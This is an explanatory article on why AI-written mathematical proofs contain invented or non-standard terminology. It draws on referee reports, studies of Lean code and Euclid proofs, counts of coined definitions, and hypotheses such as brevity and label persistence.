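# Idiosyncratic terminology in AI-generated mathematics: why models invent vocabulary and why people struggle to read it

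## What counts as idiosyncratic terminology in a proof?

Idiosyncratic terminology in AI-generated mathematics is vocabulary in a language model's proof that mathematicians in the field do not share. Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have improved very quickly at mathematics. In July 2025, several solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that by February 2026, models could solve more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. Models have since settled problems that had been open for decades, and many mathematicians find the resulting proofs very hard to read.

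The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study, surveyed mathematicians and received over 600 replies. Its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), ask AI companies to publish proofs in the style of a traditional paper, free of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology that renders them virtually incomprehensible". Wordiness and non-standard terminology are separate faults, and a proof can have just one of them.

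### Definitions and standard names

A mathematical definition gives a name to an exact condition. For example, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge runs from one group to the other. This definition is an agreement to write one word in place of a sentence, so it cannot be false. The correctness of a proof does not depend on the names it uses, because replacing "bipartite" with the full condition wherever it occurs would leave the argument just as valid or invalid as before.

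Readers rely heavily on defined terms because research papers build definitions on top of other definitions, many layers deep, and nobody could hold the fully expanded version in mind. A standard term also lets readers look up known results. For example, a reader can search for "bipartite" and find many theorems, including that a graph is bipartite exactly when it contains no closed loop with an odd number of edges. A reader who recognises the word can apply that fact without needing it explained.

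An author proposes a name in a paper, and other authors adopt it, replace it or ignore it; no authority assigns it. If it catches on, students learn it from textbooks. At seminars, the audience can ask what a word means and point out that it already means something else. *Responsible Release* lists this among the profession's norms: authors understand their own papers, and those with an important result give talks about it and answer questions. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, hold that a theorem counts as believed only once people have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it, a position they first took with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago. Their essay is a polemic about theorems, but names plausibly spread the same way, since a term survives when the readers of one paper start using it in their own. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in Zulip Chat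 Archive's *Discussion* (2025), a thread among people who work on computer-checked proofs, that the work of finding a proof affects how people present it, including changes of notation from the earlier literature.

A newer route is mathlib, the shared library for Lean, a computer language in which people write proofs that a program can check. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, it has over two million lines of curated code, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate school. Code that uses a notion from mathlib has to refer to it by the library's name, so mathlib is about as close as mathematics comes to a register of terms. Its contributors also argue over the definitions themselves. Joseph Myers, writing in the Zulip thread, described the product as a common understanding of why each part of the theory is set up the way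 it is. Myers worried that an AI might produce a thousand tidy proofs from awkward definitions without ever complaining that the definitions ought to change. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) write that, for people formalizing mathematics by hand, part of the joy is finding that a concept would be more elegant or more useful in another form.

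### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the text before it. The model learns these probabilities in training, mostly from human writing. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, academic papers and news, and tried to exclude AI-written text. Models learn standard mathematical vocabulary from such papers and books, but no step checks their words against a dictionary. If a model makes up a label on page two, that label becomes part of the text it uses to compute page three, so the label can recur there even if it was never defined.

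Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, some procedure scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. For a problem with a short answer, the procedure can compare the model's final answer with the right one. Full proofs are harder to score because their correctness is hard to establish without expert review, as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes. A proof checker such as Lean, or a second model acting as grader, can stand in for the expert. The score covers only what the developers choose to measure, which can include clear writing. If only the final answer counts, a solution that uses the term "bipartite" and one that uses a private label for the same thing get the same reward.

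### Reasoning trace, write-up and formal proof

An AI proof can reach the world as three different texts, with different readers.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what the model writes while it works, including attempts, calculations, dead ends and notes for later steps. Developers may inspect it, but it mainly serves the model, which computes each further step from it. Outsiders seldom see a trace, but Quanta Magazine prints a fragment of one from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which the Gemini model writes programs and gradually improves them in search of solutions. In the middle of a problem about permutations (ways of reordering a list), the model wrote "a 'Crazy Ivan' maneuver", a term from submarine warfare for a sharp turn to detect a pursuer.

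The write-up is the paper or answer meant for readers, and people and models often both contribute to it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an announcement from the summer of 2026, reports that an internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. An odd word in one of those manuscripts could come from the original derivation, the model's later work on the manuscript, or a human editor.

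A formal proof is written in a computer language such as Lean. It reduces each line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. People used to write this code slowly, by hand. Models now write much of it, and it is meant first for the program that checks it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

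Lean checks that the proof in a file establishes the statement in that file, given the definitions the file uses. A person has to judge whether the statement and definitions mean what a mathematician would take them to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example named "FermatsLastTheorem". It states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement and does not check whether the name fits it. The name is wrong because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it would pass.

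Human experts have checked the definitions in mathlib, so Xena treats those as trustworthy. Somebody has to read any other definitions, which can be long. One recent attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed over 10,000 lines on top of mathlib. Lean won't compile a proof that uses a name with no definition, so a reader puzzled by a word in the write-up can look for its counterpart in the code. This helps only if the two texts correspond. Avigad and colleagues report that in many of the pairs in OpenAI's October 2026 release, the write-up and the code diverge in subtle or significant ways.

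The public usually sees the write-up, often the Lean code, and almost never the raw trace. OpenAI published a model's narration of its thinking along with its ten results. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes this as a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof came together, working from traces that OpenAI kept unpublished. For the 722 manuscripts of October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offers ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, object to calling these compressed accounts "reasoning traces". The distinction matters for studying vocabulary because a summary may omit strange terms or introduce new ones. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* had asked for a chain of thought with every result, summarized if necessary, and had strongly encouraged companies to release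 the model's first outputs from before any clean-up. Those first outputs would be more useful here than summaries. Without them or the traces, an outsider can rarely tell when a term in a published proof first appeared or how the model used it.

Human mathematicians hide their working too. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) observes that published literature concentrates on successful proofs at the expense of the processes that led to them. Tao, who had worked with AlphaEvolve, wrote in the Zulip thread that its intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Later in the thread, Timothy Chow defended hiding some of the working, arguing that a record of every misstep can clutter the exposition. However, a reader would need that record to find out where a word came from.

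### Four kinds of unfamiliar term

A term is idiosyncratic if it departs from the usage of its field. Standard terms can still sound strange to a layperson. "Perverse sheaf", for example, is standard in algebraic geometry, so a model that uses it in the usual sense is not being idiosyncratic. Terms that do depart from a field's usage fall into four kinds. The examples of each kind do not come from real proofs.

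- A new name for a new notion: "Call a vertex *starved* if fewer than a tenth of its neighbours lie in the set A." The condition matters only inside this one argument and has no established name.
- A new name for a notion that already has one: "Call a graph *two-shored* if its vertices split into two groups with every edge running between them." This is a bipartite graph.
- A borrowed term, which is standard in one field and turns up in another: "The *viscosity* of a finite increasing list of whole numbers is the largest gap between consecutive entries." Here the word has changed its meaning on the way from fluid physics. A borrowed term can also keep its old meaning.
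- Undefined shorthand, a label that appears as if the reader already knew it: "By the second budget, the remaining sum is below 1/2", in a text that nowhere explains what the second budget is.

"Starved" and "two-shored" are both coined terms, meaning words the model introduces itself, but "two-shored" causes the reader much more trouble. "Starved" takes a moment to learn, and an author who needs that condition on every page more or less has to name it. "Two-shored" obscures the connection to bipartite graphs. A reader who misses that connection can't use the theorem about odd loops, and a literature search for the new word will turn up nothing useful. "Viscosity" creates false expectations, since a reader who knows some physics may look for an analogy that the proof never uses. "The second budget" is the worst case, because the reader has to reconstruct a definition from the places where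 the label occurs, and two readers may reconstruct it differently.

These kinds overlap. A borrowed term that the proof doesn't define is also undefined shorthand. Sorting terms also takes expertise, because readers can't tell that a word renames an existing notion unless they know the existing name. When a proof draws on several fields, few people may know the vocabulary of all of them.

### Other reasons a proof can be hard to read

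Notation is closely related to terminology. Writing τ(v) for the number of triangles through a vertex v introduces a symbol, while calling that number the vertex's "temperature" introduces a term. Too many symbols can stop a reader from following a proof even if it introduces no new terms. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher whose open problem an AI had solved describes the proof as superficially well written but short on intuition and full of "different notation". The researcher suspects a deeper cause: the model kept working through complications where most people would have stopped to look for something simpler.

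Invented references can look like undefined shorthand because both refer to something the reader cannot find. But the model could have spelled out what its shorthand meant, whereas an invented lemma or paper has no content behind it. Plain errors are also different from idiosyncratic terminology. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts over a sign error, which clearer terminology would not have fixed.

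Readers can easily mistake a proof's length for a problem with its terminology, because a long proof gives them more to get lost in. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI proofs tend to build from the ground up where a person would cite an established result, and suggests that this contributes to their verbosity. A model could do this using only standard terms. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured something similar in Lean code, where the choice of names doesn't affect the logic. The method compares a proof with a version that has no lemmas, the intermediate results that let an author prove something once and use it many times. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for mathlib. Among proofs that use no automation, the gap was narrower, at 55% against 86%.

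Finally, a text may leave out the context of its argument. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) criticizes AI-generated papers for frequently failing to relate a result to the earlier literature, or to give an overview that lets readers decide whether the proof is worth their time. Replacing odd words with standard ones would not fix either omission.

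## How hard are AI proofs to read, and how much of that is vocabulary?

Experts have found some AI proofs close to unreadable and others about as clear as an ordinary research paper. The most detailed complaints come from the referees of First Proof, the series of research-level tests, who mention laboured detail, skipped steps and missing citations more often than strange words. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how AI proofs differ from human ones, but none counted unfamiliar terms in write-ups, so the evidence on vocabulary is mostly indirect.

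### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Most of the manuscripts came from a model it had not released. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported results on special cases of another 27%.

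People can admire a theorem without having followed its proof. Some mathematicians responded to OpenAI's release with awe, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). One paper in the release shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper runs to 199 pages, while the theorem's statement takes nine lines in Lean, as Leech and colleagues point out, and a number theorist can see from the statement alone how strong the result is.

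In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, had he received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee doesn't name the paper or explain why he couldn't follow it, so the anecdote shows that an expert who cared about a problem could give up on the solution, but not whether terminology was to blame.

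*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collected mathematicians' gut feelings in the days after the release. Henry Wilton, who cared about a dozen or so of the problems, had only glanced at the write-ups but thought they "vary wildly in quality" and expected that checking and digesting them would take months. Roman Sauer found a favourite trick, replacing a manifold (a curved space) with an object from another branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". At least in those two cases, a specialist could identify a central idea within days.

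Some of the reading load comes from proofs that depend on other new proofs, rather than from how any single paper is written. For example, one of the manuscripts shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It is 62 pages long, and Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the same release. A reader who wants to be sure of the theorem has to read three unfamiliar papers.

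The First Proof tests provide better examples than Lee's colleague or Wilton, neither of whom names a word that made reading harder. Specialists in those tests had to read every solution closely and explain their verdicts.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A month before the big release, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid.

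The write-up is 166 pages long, a tiny fraction of the text produced in finding the proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, copies of a model working in parallel, which found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens, nearly 800 million for each page of the final paper. GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean.

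The proof was also hard to read because few people knew its method. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singular flow by stacking infinitely many well-behaved ones in layers. Most people working on the problem had relied on computer-assisted estimates instead. Experts on fluids who haven't followed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers must learn an unfamiliar strategy before they can understand the proof, even if its wording is ordinary.

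The harshest comment in that story came from Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who wrote that an AI-generated proof was "the most horrendous I have ever read". He was describing a proof from his separate project with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, not OpenAI's proof. Their project concerned the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By 22 August the pair had a version that Lean had verified. They planned a more elegant write-up, but Quanta Magazine reports that they released their work early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, calling it "AI slop". Even a leading specialist in the field found the proof dreadful to read, and part of the problem was a lack of time to rewrite it. Buckmaster did not say whether the trouble lay in the words, the order or the amount of detail.

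Aryal describes a preprint by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who compared OpenAI's written proof closely with its Lean code and found places where the two disagree. In one place, the written proof needs four extra derivatives (a measure of how smooth a function has to be), but the Lean result it cites uses five. They caution that such mismatches do not settle whether the written proof is right.

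### What the First Proof referees objected to

First Proof gives AI systems research problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in June 2026, when the organisers ran four systems on ten problems and received 39 solutions. Thirty experts refereed the solutions at Harvard over two days. At least two referees read each solution, without knowing which system had written it. The organisers told them to put correctness first, but also asked for comments on the exposition.

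This is the best public record of experts reading AI proofs. The table sorts the main complaints by cause.

| Cause | What the referees reported |
|---|---|
| Wording | Some statements were hard to understand as phrased, though a reader could generally work them out |
| Notation | One solution introduced symbols it did not need |
| Trivial detail | One solution proved things no mathematician would bother to prove, and was so pedantic that referees lost the thread |
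| Skipped steps | Many solutions treated routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" |
| Ordering and overview | One solution had an unhelpful overview; another had a summary halfway through that was misleading or simply wrong |
| Missing motivation | One solution ground through computations without explaining the idea behind them |
| Missing figures | None of the solutions to a geometry problem had diagrams, which readers in that field need |
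| Missing sources | Many solutions left out relevant papers, or cited papers that did not contain the result |

Only the rows on wording and notation concern vocabulary, and the complaint about wording was mild. The referee who made it still thought the solution was correct and its problems were essentially expository. Length does not appear in the table because the organisers capped each solution at twelve pages, so the tests can't show how length affects the readability of a 166-page paper.

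Proofs that spell out trivial details but skip other steps are particularly unpleasant to read. Human authors usually write more where the proof is difficult, so readers take a long passage as a sign that it matters. If a model writes at length about routine matters, this sign misleads them, and a referee has to check every short sentence in case it glosses over the key step.

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called refereeing this material "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. But the verdicts don't measure readability. Abouzaid and colleagues told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution should get at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition, so a very poorly written solution could still pass. The scores from the next round of tests, in October 2026, also measure correctness rather than readability.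 *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the five systems passed 9, 7, 4, 3 and 0 of the ten problems.

#### Same model, similar argument, different prose

Two solutions to a problem in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, differed much more in their writing than in their mathematics. One came from a program, built by a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, that calls GPT-5.5 Pro many times. The other was OpenAI's entry, which used the same model with a single prompt asking for careful lemmas and the standards of rigour and scholarship usual in the mathematical literature. The referees passed both. The Los Angeles solution was the pedantic one in the table, with the unhelpful overview and unneeded notation. The referees thought OpenAI's solution had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than a typical human solution.

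This is only one problem, and the difference could be luck. Still, the same model produced much the same argument twice and wrote it up well only once, which counts against the view that AI proofs are hard to read because the models think in some alien way.

#### Terms that came from somebody else's paper

The geometry problem was a variation on a theorem by Richard Schwartz about how short a strip of paper can be and still be twisted into a Möbius band. Schwartz's paper uses some terms of its own, including "T-patterns" and "bends". One of the AI solutions used the same terms, and even the same letters for the same objects, but never cited Schwartz. The referees objected to the lack of credit.

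Using a specialist's term without citing its source can look like coining a new one. A reader who has never seen Schwartz's paper would probably take "T-pattern" for the model's invention, and would have no reference to follow. Some complaints about non-standard terminology may therefore be about missing sources, but a reader would need to know the literature well to tell which.

Unfamiliar notation did not always deter the referees. The second half of the same solution contained a construction from six triangles that surprised them. They called its notation and proof "surprisingly comprehensible" for something without figures, and were impressed once they had untangled it.

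#### A criterion that already had a name

The clearest case where a standard name would have helped is a problem in probability. Some coins each land heads with probability p, and each coin has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p.

One system proved this for p = 1/k, where k is any positive integer, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Its main tool was what the editors call a "coloring criterion". After trivial rescaling, this criterion is a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost forty years old. The conjecture states that if n real numbers have a nonnegative sum and n is at least 4k, then at least (n − 1 choose k − 1) of the groups of k numbers also have a nonnegative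 sum.

The solution never mentioned the conjecture. If the system had recognised it, it could have looked up a theorem by Alexey Pokrovskiy that proves a weak form, and this would have settled the original question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. That range is tiny, but it is a whole interval, whereas the system had only isolated values at the lower end. One would expect a private name to make existing results like this harder to find.

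This example is limited evidence of a terminology problem. The phrase "coloring criterion" may be the editors' summary rather than the model's own term. The mathematicians who set the problem, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, also regarded spotting the connection as the main novelty of their own solution. The system missed something that experts find hard to see, so it would be unfair to call this a lapse of terminology. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and new.

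### What AI proofs of Euclid cite

Referees' remarks are informative but hard to quantify. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* takes a more quantitative approach, comparing models' proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook of geometry and number theory, with those in Thomas Heath's classic English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a model saw only the statement and a list of what it could cite: Euclid's postulates, general axioms and definitions, and all the earlier propositions.

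The comparison rests on the Jaccard similarity, which measures how far two sets overlap. If A and B are the sets of items that two proofs cite, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of items that both proofs cite divided by the number that at least one of them cites. Suppose that one proof cites items 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another cites 3, 4 and 5. They share two items out of five, so the similarity is 0.4. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

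Across the propositions, two runs of Claude Opus had an average similarity of about 0.68, compared with about 0.37 between a run of Opus and Heath's text. Some agreement between the Opus runs is unsurprising because they come from the same model. But the other two models also tended to resemble Opus more than they resembled Heath.

The proofs differ most in what they cite. About 40% of Opus's citations went to definitions, postulates and axioms, compared with 13% in the human text. Proposition 5.18 is an extreme case, where the two proofs have no citations in common. It states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. The human proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions, while the AI proof checks the claim directly from Euclid's definition of equal ratios.

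Most of the differences were less dramatic than that. The researchers had another AI system classify the proofs and checked samples by hand. In about 68% of cases, Opus followed the same line of argument as Heath at a different level of detail, for instance by citing an axiom that Heath leaves unstated. Only about 27% used a different argument. The models also had instructions to list every item they used, while Euclid's text never cites many of its own definitions, so part of the gap between 40% and 13% reflects stricter record-keeping. Record-keeping can't explain the whole gap, because the models still cited propositions from further back in the book when the researchers looked only at citations of earlier propositions.

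This looks a lot like a measure of the trivial detail that people complain about. Citing more items doesn't always make a proof longer, though. GPT-6 Astra cited the most items per proposition but averaged only 375 words per proof, compared with 314 for Heath, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions changed its similarity to Heath by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

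The experiment is useful here mainly because it largely rules out vocabulary as an explanation. Euclid supplies the definitions, and the score counts citations, so coined words would not affect it. The models still had a recognisable style, so an AI proof can evidently feel foreign even when its vocabulary is familiar. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for modern research, where authors have to choose many of their own concepts.

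### Names and structure in Lean code

Of the three studies, only Aryal's analysis of OpenAI's Lean library quantifies naming, and it does so for code, not prose. Aryal trained a simple language model on mathlib, the human-maintained library, to predict each token from the four before it, then measured how badly the model predicted OpenAI's code, in bits per token. A token to which the model gave probability p contributes log₂(1/p) bits, so text that averages 7 bits per token is about as unpredictable as a choice among 2⁷ = 128 equally likely tokens.

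OpenAI's code averages 7.00 bits of surprisal per token, a measure of how hard the code is for the model to predict, compared with 5.15 for Mathlib code that the model had not seen. These figures are equivalent to choosing among 128 and about 36 equally likely tokens. Names account for 76% of the gap. The method breaks each name into pieces, so a new name adds many bits only if its parts are unfamiliar. Subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's code was harder to predict in each of the 17 areas of mathematics with enough code to compare.

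People also use strange names when they write mathematics for one result. Aryal ran the same test on Lean code that people had written for particular research results, such as a proof of Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and it averaged 6.67 bits per token. The gap between this code and mathlib is more than four fifths as large as the gap between OpenAI's code and mathlib. Two parts of the human projects were meant for inclusion in mathlib, and those averaged 5.15, the same as mathlib. So people's names become conventional when they write for a shared library.

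Some difference remains, since a random sample of OpenAI's code is more surprising than a random sample of the human research code 74% of the time. Aryal does not report how much of this smaller gap comes from names and how much from other features. Names in code also include labels for lemmas and temporary assumptions, which are not words for mathematical notions.

To study structure without names, Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen OpenAI projects. Compiling turns a Lean file into a proof term, a tree in which every node is one logical step. Changing the names doesn't change the size of the tree. Aryal then looked at intermediate claims, the small facts an author proves on the way to a theorem.

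Here is a simple example. To show that a ≤ c + 1, given a ≤ b and b ≤ c, an author can first state the claim a ≤ c and then finish. The proof uses this claim only once, so stating it separately makes the tree slightly bigger than putting its proof directly where it is needed. In general, a claim whose proof has size s, and which the author uses u times, saves space when

(u − 1)s > u + 1.

If s is 10, a claim used once fails the test (0 < 2) and a claim used twice passes it (10 > 3).

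Aryal also estimated how much each proof could shrink if its author named every repeated piece worth naming. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps when written without intermediate claims. The author's own claims, arranged as well as possible, shorten it to 800 steps, and naming every useful repeat would shorten it to 500. The author has achieved log₂(1000/800) out of a possible log₂(1000/500), or 32% of the available compression. OpenAI's library as a whole achieves about the same percentage.

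| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the text (bits per token) | 5.15 | 6.67 | 7.00 |
| Steps per theorem (median) | 18.5 | 29.0 | 27.0 |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |
| Proofs made larger by their intermediate claims | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Available compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

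OpenAI's library resembles the human research projects in the length of its proofs and is fairly close to them in its names. It differs more in how it divides a proof into parts. It contains many claims that don't shorten the proof, and it repeats arguments that could have been proved once. The middle column is rough because the human sample has only eleven compiled projects from two efforts.

These patterns don't obviously make a proof harder to read. An intermediate claim used once makes the tree bigger, but it may help the reader by marking a stage in the argument, and 74% of the claims in mathlib's own proofs are of this kind. Repeated arguments are more likely to be a nuisance, because the reader has to notice that the second is the same as the first. The effects are also small in absolute terms, since naming repeated pieces could halve the size of only a few per cent of the proofs.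 The figures describe how the models organise formal mathematics, in proof terms that hardly anyone reads, and a write-up of the same theorem might be organised quite differently.

### New definitions in answers to open conjectures

The closest thing to a count of coined terms comes from Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*. To see how models do on ordinary conjectures rather than famous ones, they drew 200 at random from recent mathematics papers. GPT-5.6 Sol tried all 200, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the 118 that were left, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried the 92 left after that. Together the models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples.

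Jenne and colleagues counted the definitions that the model introduced itself in each of the 410 responses, excluding any from the source paper, other literature or standard mathematics. Of these responses, 340 (83%) had none, 43 had one, and the most in any response was six. The responses contained many lemmas and theorems, so the models were dividing up their arguments without defining new notions.

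This seems to conflict with the view of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence that non-standard terminology helps make AI proofs incomprehensible. The models' instructions may partly explain the discrepancy. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt included the sentence "Do not invent definitions, theorem statements, citations, or computational results." This was presumably meant to prevent fabrication, but a model could interpret it as a ban on new terms. The prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro did not contain that sentence, yet the share of responses with a new definition still fell from about 23% to 14%. It was 10% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, whose prompt was almost identical. That sentence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason. However, these later attempts started from the earlier ones and may have reused their concepts. All the prompts also asked for theorems, lemmas and proofs, but not definitions,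 as separate items.

The problems may matter more than the prompts. According to an AI reviewer, about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models were objects that would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Showing that a conjecture fails for the cycle with five vertices, for example, requires no new concepts. Jenne and colleagues connect the lack of definitions with a lack of novelty. Complaints about terminology mostly concern a different kind of text, such as a 199-page proof about the zeta function.

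The count also covers only explicit definitions, so it can miss terms that a model introduces without defining them. One response described the "core perimeter inequality" in an earlier attempt as false. Another called a graph with a single vertex a "literal counterexample", where a mathematician would more likely call it trivial or degenerate. Readers can guess what "literal counterexample" means, but they can't tell what the "core perimeter inequality" is without reading the earlier attempt. A model can give an inequality a name like that without writing a definition that the study would have counted.

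A low number of definitions could therefore mean that a model sticks to standard vocabulary or that it uses labels without explaining them.

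## Why do models coin terms during long derivations?

No experiment has isolated why models coin terms in mathematical derivations, but five explanations are plausible, and several may hold at once. Short names save text, and a name that appears early in a text tends to recur. Training often scores a model's results but not its wording. A model may also fail to recall the standard name, or pick up labels from other agents it works with. The training explanation has the most evidence, though it better explains why odd vocabulary survives than where it comes from. Nearly all the evidence comes from school arithmetic, programming or puzzles rather than research mathematics.

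### Short names save text

Suppose that a condition takes L words to spell out, its name takes n words, and the derivation refers to it k times. Spelling it out every time takes kL words. With a name, the definition takes L + n words and the references take kn, so naming saves

k(L − n) − (L + n)

words. For a 40-word condition with a two-word name and 30 references, that is 30 × 38 − 42 = 1,098 words out of 1,200. Naming a condition that the text mentions only once wastes four words, but two references already repay the cost. Aryal's rule for when an intermediate claim shortens a Lean proof, (u − 1)s > u + 1, is the same calculation with a name of length 1.

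In the example, leaving the name undefined saves another 42 words, which is little next to 1,098. Brevity is therefore a good reason to coin a term, but not to leave it undefined.

A new name is easier for a model to keep track of than for a human reader. When the model writes page 90, the definition on page 2 is usually still in its context, but a human reader has to remember it or turn back. If the reader turns back at ten of the 30 references, and finding and rereading the definition takes as long as reading 120 words each time, that adds the equivalent of 1,200 words of reading, which is more than the name saved.

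Programmers call the compressed style of Anthropic's coding agents "Claudish". In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements built from compact technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". A post on the forum LessWrong, *why does claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, points out that literal translations into ordinary English are much longer. A commenter there adds that a model's concepts need to be useful only within one working session, while a mathematician's must stay useful through months of sleep and distraction.

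Claudish does not always save text, however. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) includes an example from Deng's Claudish translator: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The plain version, "Only owners can merge", is three words shorter, so the jargon in that sentence must have a cause other than saving text.

Lean code also counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that models name things mainly to save text. If they did, they would name whatever they used most. Aryal found that proofs in OpenAI's library used 82% of their intermediate claims exactly once and 16% more than once, compared with 74% and 25% in mathlib. In a sphere-packing proof by Math Inc's AI system Gauss, 88% of the claims were also used only once, and the proofs achieved just 14% of the possible compression. These systems named steps that they used once and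 wrote out repeated steps that a name would have shortened.

That evidence is about names for proved facts in code, and terms for concepts in prose may behave differently. Naming a step may also help a model keep track of a long argument, even if it makes the text longer. A more direct test would be to count how often models reuse their coined terms in reasoning traces. If most terms appeared only once after their definition, brevity could not explain them.

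### Early labels recur

A model predicts each word from the text so far, so even an unlikely early choice of word can determine what a concept is called for the rest of a derivation. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of choosing "saturated" when it first needs a word for some condition. If it does choose "saturated", then by the time the word has appeared twenty times in that sense, the model is almost certain to use it again.

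Repeating a term throughout a derivation is mostly helpful, because a proof whose terms changed halfway through would be much harder to read. Repetition explains why a strange term persists, but not why the model chose it over a standard one.

Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, reproduces an account of how such terms build up. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and found that in a few reinforcement learning tasks, the model started to use "invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis" during long attempts. One attempt was at what looks like a game of patience in which the player can park cards in a few spare cells. The model wrote repeatedly of "windows", such as the "9♥-window", apparently meaning the stretch of play when a card occupies a cell. It called three cards that got in each other's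 way "THE TRIANGLE". A reader who knows the game could probably work out both terms.

Anthropic also reported that the model typically returned to ordinary language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. So a model can stop writing in jargon even when its earlier text contains it. This limits how much repetition can explain, especially in write-ups, which models produce for people to read.

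One could test the effect by giving a model the same problem many times. If early choices matter most, the model should keep the same labels within each attempt but use different ones across attempts. If the same odd label recurs across attempts, the model must have learned it in training. Some Claudish seems to come from training, since Deng kept noticing Claude using the same expressions.
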